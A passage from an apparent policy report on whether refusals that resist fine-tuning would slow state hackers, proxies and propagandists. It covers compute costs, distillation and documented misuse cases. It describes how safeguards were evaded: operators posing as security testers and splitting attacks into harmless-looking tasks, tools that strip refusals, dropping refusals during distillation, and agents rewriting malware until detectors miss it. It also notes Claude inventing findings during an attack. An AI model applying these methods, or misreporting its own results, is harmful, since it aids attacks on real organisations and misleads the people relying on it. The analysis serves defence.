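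Persistence may now predict which newcomers are dangerous better than skill does. The man who breached 14 companies left more than 1,000 agent sessions, and the hacktivist kept going for a month. Safeguards that rely on inconvenience have the least effect on such persistent people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 low-skill offenders are persistent and would do 90 percent of the group's harm. If a durable refusal made 80 percent of the casual offenders give up but only 20 percent of the persistent ones, it would stop 77 percent of the people but prevent only 26 percent of the harm.

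## State programs: training, copying and using other models

State programs can pay people to keep trying and can hire engineers, so people often call durable refusals irrelevant to states. This is close to true for governments with a domestic frontier AI developer. It is more doubtful for governments without one, and for the contractors and proxies who do some state hacking and propaganda, because many contractors and proxies have small budgets and use whatever models they can find.

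### Which states can train their own model

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token gives a rough idea of the cost. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That much compute would cost about $28 million at the price used in the earlier $40 estimate for undoing a data filter, and would take roughly 3,200 H100 chips running for three months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $300 million and need around 36,000 chips for the same time. These figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Even so, the $80 million that Iraq spent on biological weapons would have paid for the smaller run.

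Chips and experienced staff may be harder to get than money. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and announced tighter limits in November 2026, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. A smaller country under sanctions might have $28 million and still struggle to buy or rent 3,200 chips.

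The United States and China both have developers at or within months of the frontier. If either government wants a model without refusals, it can ask a developer for one instead of removing the refusals itself. The developer normally still has the weights from before it trained the model to refuse, and could hand those over or train a special version. A company might resist, but its government can use contracts, laws and sometimes threats to persuade it. Governments seldom publish such arrangements, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

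### Adapting somebody else's model

A state can also start from an open-weight model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta couldn't enforce the prohibition against people who already had the weights.

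A durable refusal would probably not have hindered them. Developers want models with durable refusals to remain open to ordinary fine-tuning, and a question about military doctrine looks much like a question about history. Much of what armies and spy agencies want from a language model is office work of this kind.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes the best-documented case from 2025, a Russian proxy's propaganda network that set up more than 300 fake news and political websites that year. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers. The network probably uses one of two popular uncensored versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both of which anyone can download.

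A network backed by a major intelligence service seems to have used the same free files as a hobbyist. But at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, because he found the models biased against Russia. Recorded Future doesn't establish whether he got the articles or trained anything on them.

The quality of the network's output also suffered. Its sites published text that included the model's complaints about unclear instructions and mentions of its knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions, but this model's small size could explain the mistakes just as well. A richer operator could have run a larger model.

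Evidence from 2026 is thinner. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described influence operations that ran DeepSeek and Qwen locally, but it is unclear whether anyone had altered those models. States may be routinely fine-tuning open-weight models without outsiders noticing.

Today, even a state program with very little money could remove ordinary refusals. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes Heretic, a free tool that can do this with two lines of instructions, in as little as a few minutes, on a $400 or so laptop. A state's lack of a domestic AI industry would matter only if refusals became much harder to remove.

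### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts x and the teacher's answers y, then adjusts the student's weights θ to make those answers more likely, by minimizing

−Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives answer y to prompt x. The developer never needs the teacher's weights. In a small example from 2024 that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

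Companies now do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's September 2026 report attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

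That same week, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Their advisory lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

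Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers outside China use it too. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations.

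People also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them offered a measurement. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it competes with the companies it accuses. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese developers could do for their own models.

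It is also unclear how far the Chinese state is involved. The American agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government" awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to distill American models. Knowing about the campaigns is a much weaker link than directing them, so they shouldn't be treated as state programs, though the Chinese state can still benefit from the resulting models.

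### Whether refusals carry over to the copy

Refusals carry over to a distilled model only if its developer leaves them in the training examples, and the developer can delete those examples and keep the rest. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer when another company distills Claude. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a related complaint that a White House official made in April, but he was more worried about political neutrality than dangerous requests.

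Resistance to fine-tuning is even less likely to carry over to the student model. It depends on how a particular set of weights responds to further training, and the teacher's answers contain no information about that. A student trained on the teacher's refusals would learn to refuse, but its refusals would be as easy to remove as ordinary ones.

The copy may also refuse harmful requests, because its developer can add its own refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, made by one of the accused companies, refused most openly malicious requests. A state program that wanted help from such a model would have to word its requests carefully, alter the weights or ask the developer for another version.

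A teacher model's refusals can limit what a student model learns from it. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, tried to collect hacking examples from Claude Fable and gave up because of its cyber safeguards. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The safeguards therefore made a well-funded company with its own frontier researchers change models, which we wouldn't expect if refusals were irrelevant to such actors. However, Fable's safeguards include filters and account monitoring that no open-weight model can have.

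Withholding dangerous answers may also protect less than it seems to. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. An open-weight model with durable refusals would still make that reasoning available to copy, and no provider would be able to notice millions of requests. Training the new model would still require computing power, and distillation can't reproduce everything the original model can do.

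### State hackers on monitored models

Many state hackers have used AI services run by American companies, even if their governments could train, copy or alter models instead. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude in September 2025 against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

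The group got past Claude's refusals without altering the model. Its operators posed as employees of security companies doing defensive tests, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The same deception would have worked just as well against refusals that resist fine-tuning. Anthropic eventually detected the group because the attack was so sustained, and banned its accounts over the following ten days. During the attack, Claude also caused the group some trouble by inventing findings and claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

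A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, followed in 2026. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that ties the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they no longer did. This shortens the time defenders normally gain by publishing a way to recognize an attacker's tools.

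In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on groups from four countries that had used Gemini in late 2025:

| Group | Country | Some uses of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| APT31 | China | Planning tests of weaknesses in American targets |
| UNC795 | China | Fixing code and researching intrusions, several days a week |
| APT42 | Iran | Researching targets, inventing personas, building malicious tools |
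| UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling defense companies while posing as recruiters |
| Unnamed propagandists | Russia, among others | Articles, satire and other propaganda |

Google disabled the accounts and saw no breakthrough abilities in any of these groups. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its own models a few months earlier in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Both findings predate most of GTG-20006's activity and the stronger agents of 2026, so they are a better guide to how states began using AI than to how much it helps them now.

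### Why they don't all use private models

Providers' records miss states that run models privately, just as they miss criminals who do, so the records make hosted models look more popular with states than they are. The real split is unknown, but suppose 80 of 100 state operations run models privately and 20 use hosted ones, and providers detect half of those 20. Their reports would describe ten operations, all on hosted models.

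But this can't explain why the operators who did appear took the risk. Anthropic could read GTG-20006's plans and tell its targets. Some operators also had other models they could use. The Chinese law-enforcement user, for example, wrote about operations running on private DeepSeek and Qwen models, but still used ChatGPT to edit status reports.

Better models probably explain much of this. GTG-1002 chose Claude when several Chinese companies offered capable models. In a 30-day check, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts connected to institutions in adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science. Claude was not officially available in their regions, so the researchers had made some effort to get access.

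Convenience matters too, especially for work that no model refuses. APT41, another Chinese group, gave Gemini the instructions for publicly available software tools and asked for explanations and examples. A private model might do this nearly as well, but someone would have to set it up and maintain it.

Bans are also a weak deterrent. Alibaba moved to a new pool of accounts when it lost the old one, and the biology platform described earlier was back within days. A ban hurts an operator more when it exposes targets or tools, but many state hackers seem to accept that risk.

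Anthropic also learned by accident about some users of Chinese services when it found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. The customers included a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army who was analyzing camera footage of one person's movements, engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau, and someone handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defense ministry. State-linked users therefore also rely on Chinese hosted models for sensitive work. The forwarded requests exclude anyone running a model privately, the users for whom durable refusals would matter most.

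### What happened when a model refused

In October 2025, the Chinese law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal delayed it by two weeks at most. The campaign achieved very little. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

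Some refusals changed what operators did but didn't make them stop using the model. Anthropic connects a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic to an influence organization that is probably under Russia's foreign intelligence service. The propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist wrote about anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected someone, even though the rest of the operation continued. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for a pro-government network that also used it to edit images.

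Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Gemini refused UNC795's attempts to create prohibited tools, but does not report what UNC795 did next. A provider cannot see what an operator does on a private model, so it cannot tell from its own records whether a refusal stopped the operator or the operator switched models.

### States with a developer, states without one, and proxies

Durable refusals in open-weight models would barely hinder a government with a frontier developer at home. The government can get a model without refusals from that developer, and in China the same companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. When state operators want a better model, as GTG-1002 did, they use hosted models, where monitoring is a more effective safeguard than durable refusals.

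The main exception is theft of a hosted model's weights. A state that stole them could run the model without the provider's monitoring and filters, so refusals would be among the few protections left. Refusals that resist fine-tuning could delay the state while its engineers tried to remove them. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss suggest that ordinary refusals would hardly slow such a team. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups it tracked in 2025, though a careful theft might go undetected.

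A government with money but no frontier developer would probably face a delay. Even at $5.9 million, the highest central estimate in the earlier table, removing a model's refusals would cost much less than training a comparable model. The government could use an older altered model in the meantime. The delay would matter most in hacking, where a few months' progress makes a large difference.

A poorer government might find the same refusal too expensive or too difficult to break, and its program would then switch to older or more permissive models. This verdict is the least certain. Google's cases show Iranian and North Korean groups using Gemini, but not whether either country could break a durable refusal. Both have skilled hackers who could probably learn to fine-tune a model. A small biological program might have no one with those skills, and there is no public evidence on how such programs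 use AI.

Contractors and proxies vary most. The Chinese undergraduates behind the exploit operation mentioned earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, used automated research to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. People with those skills would probably treat a durable refusal as an engineering problem, and it would delay them. Anthropic calls their work espionage but doesn't show that a government paid for it. They carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China.

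Propagandists have less technical skill and often less money. OpenAI describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who drafted plans for covert campaigns in Africa with budgets of up to $600,000 a year. Removing a refusal for $50,000 would use about 8 percent of that maximum. A cost of $740,000, the mid-range target for a refusal meant to last three years, would exceed it. The network would then use an older model instead. It would lose little by doing so, because Dougan's sites kept publishing with a model of eight billion parameters.

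A state sponsor could break a model's refusals once and share the altered model with its proxies. If an intelligence service spent $740,000 on this and supplied 20 proxies, the cost would be $37,000 per proxy. It might hesitate, because a proxy could leak the model or reveal where it came from. The GRU reportedly paid for Dougan's servers, but he appears to have run a free public model on them, and there is no sign that the GRU gave him a better one. His network is only one case, so it is very little evidence about proxies in general, and he had no reason to need a specialist when he chose his model.
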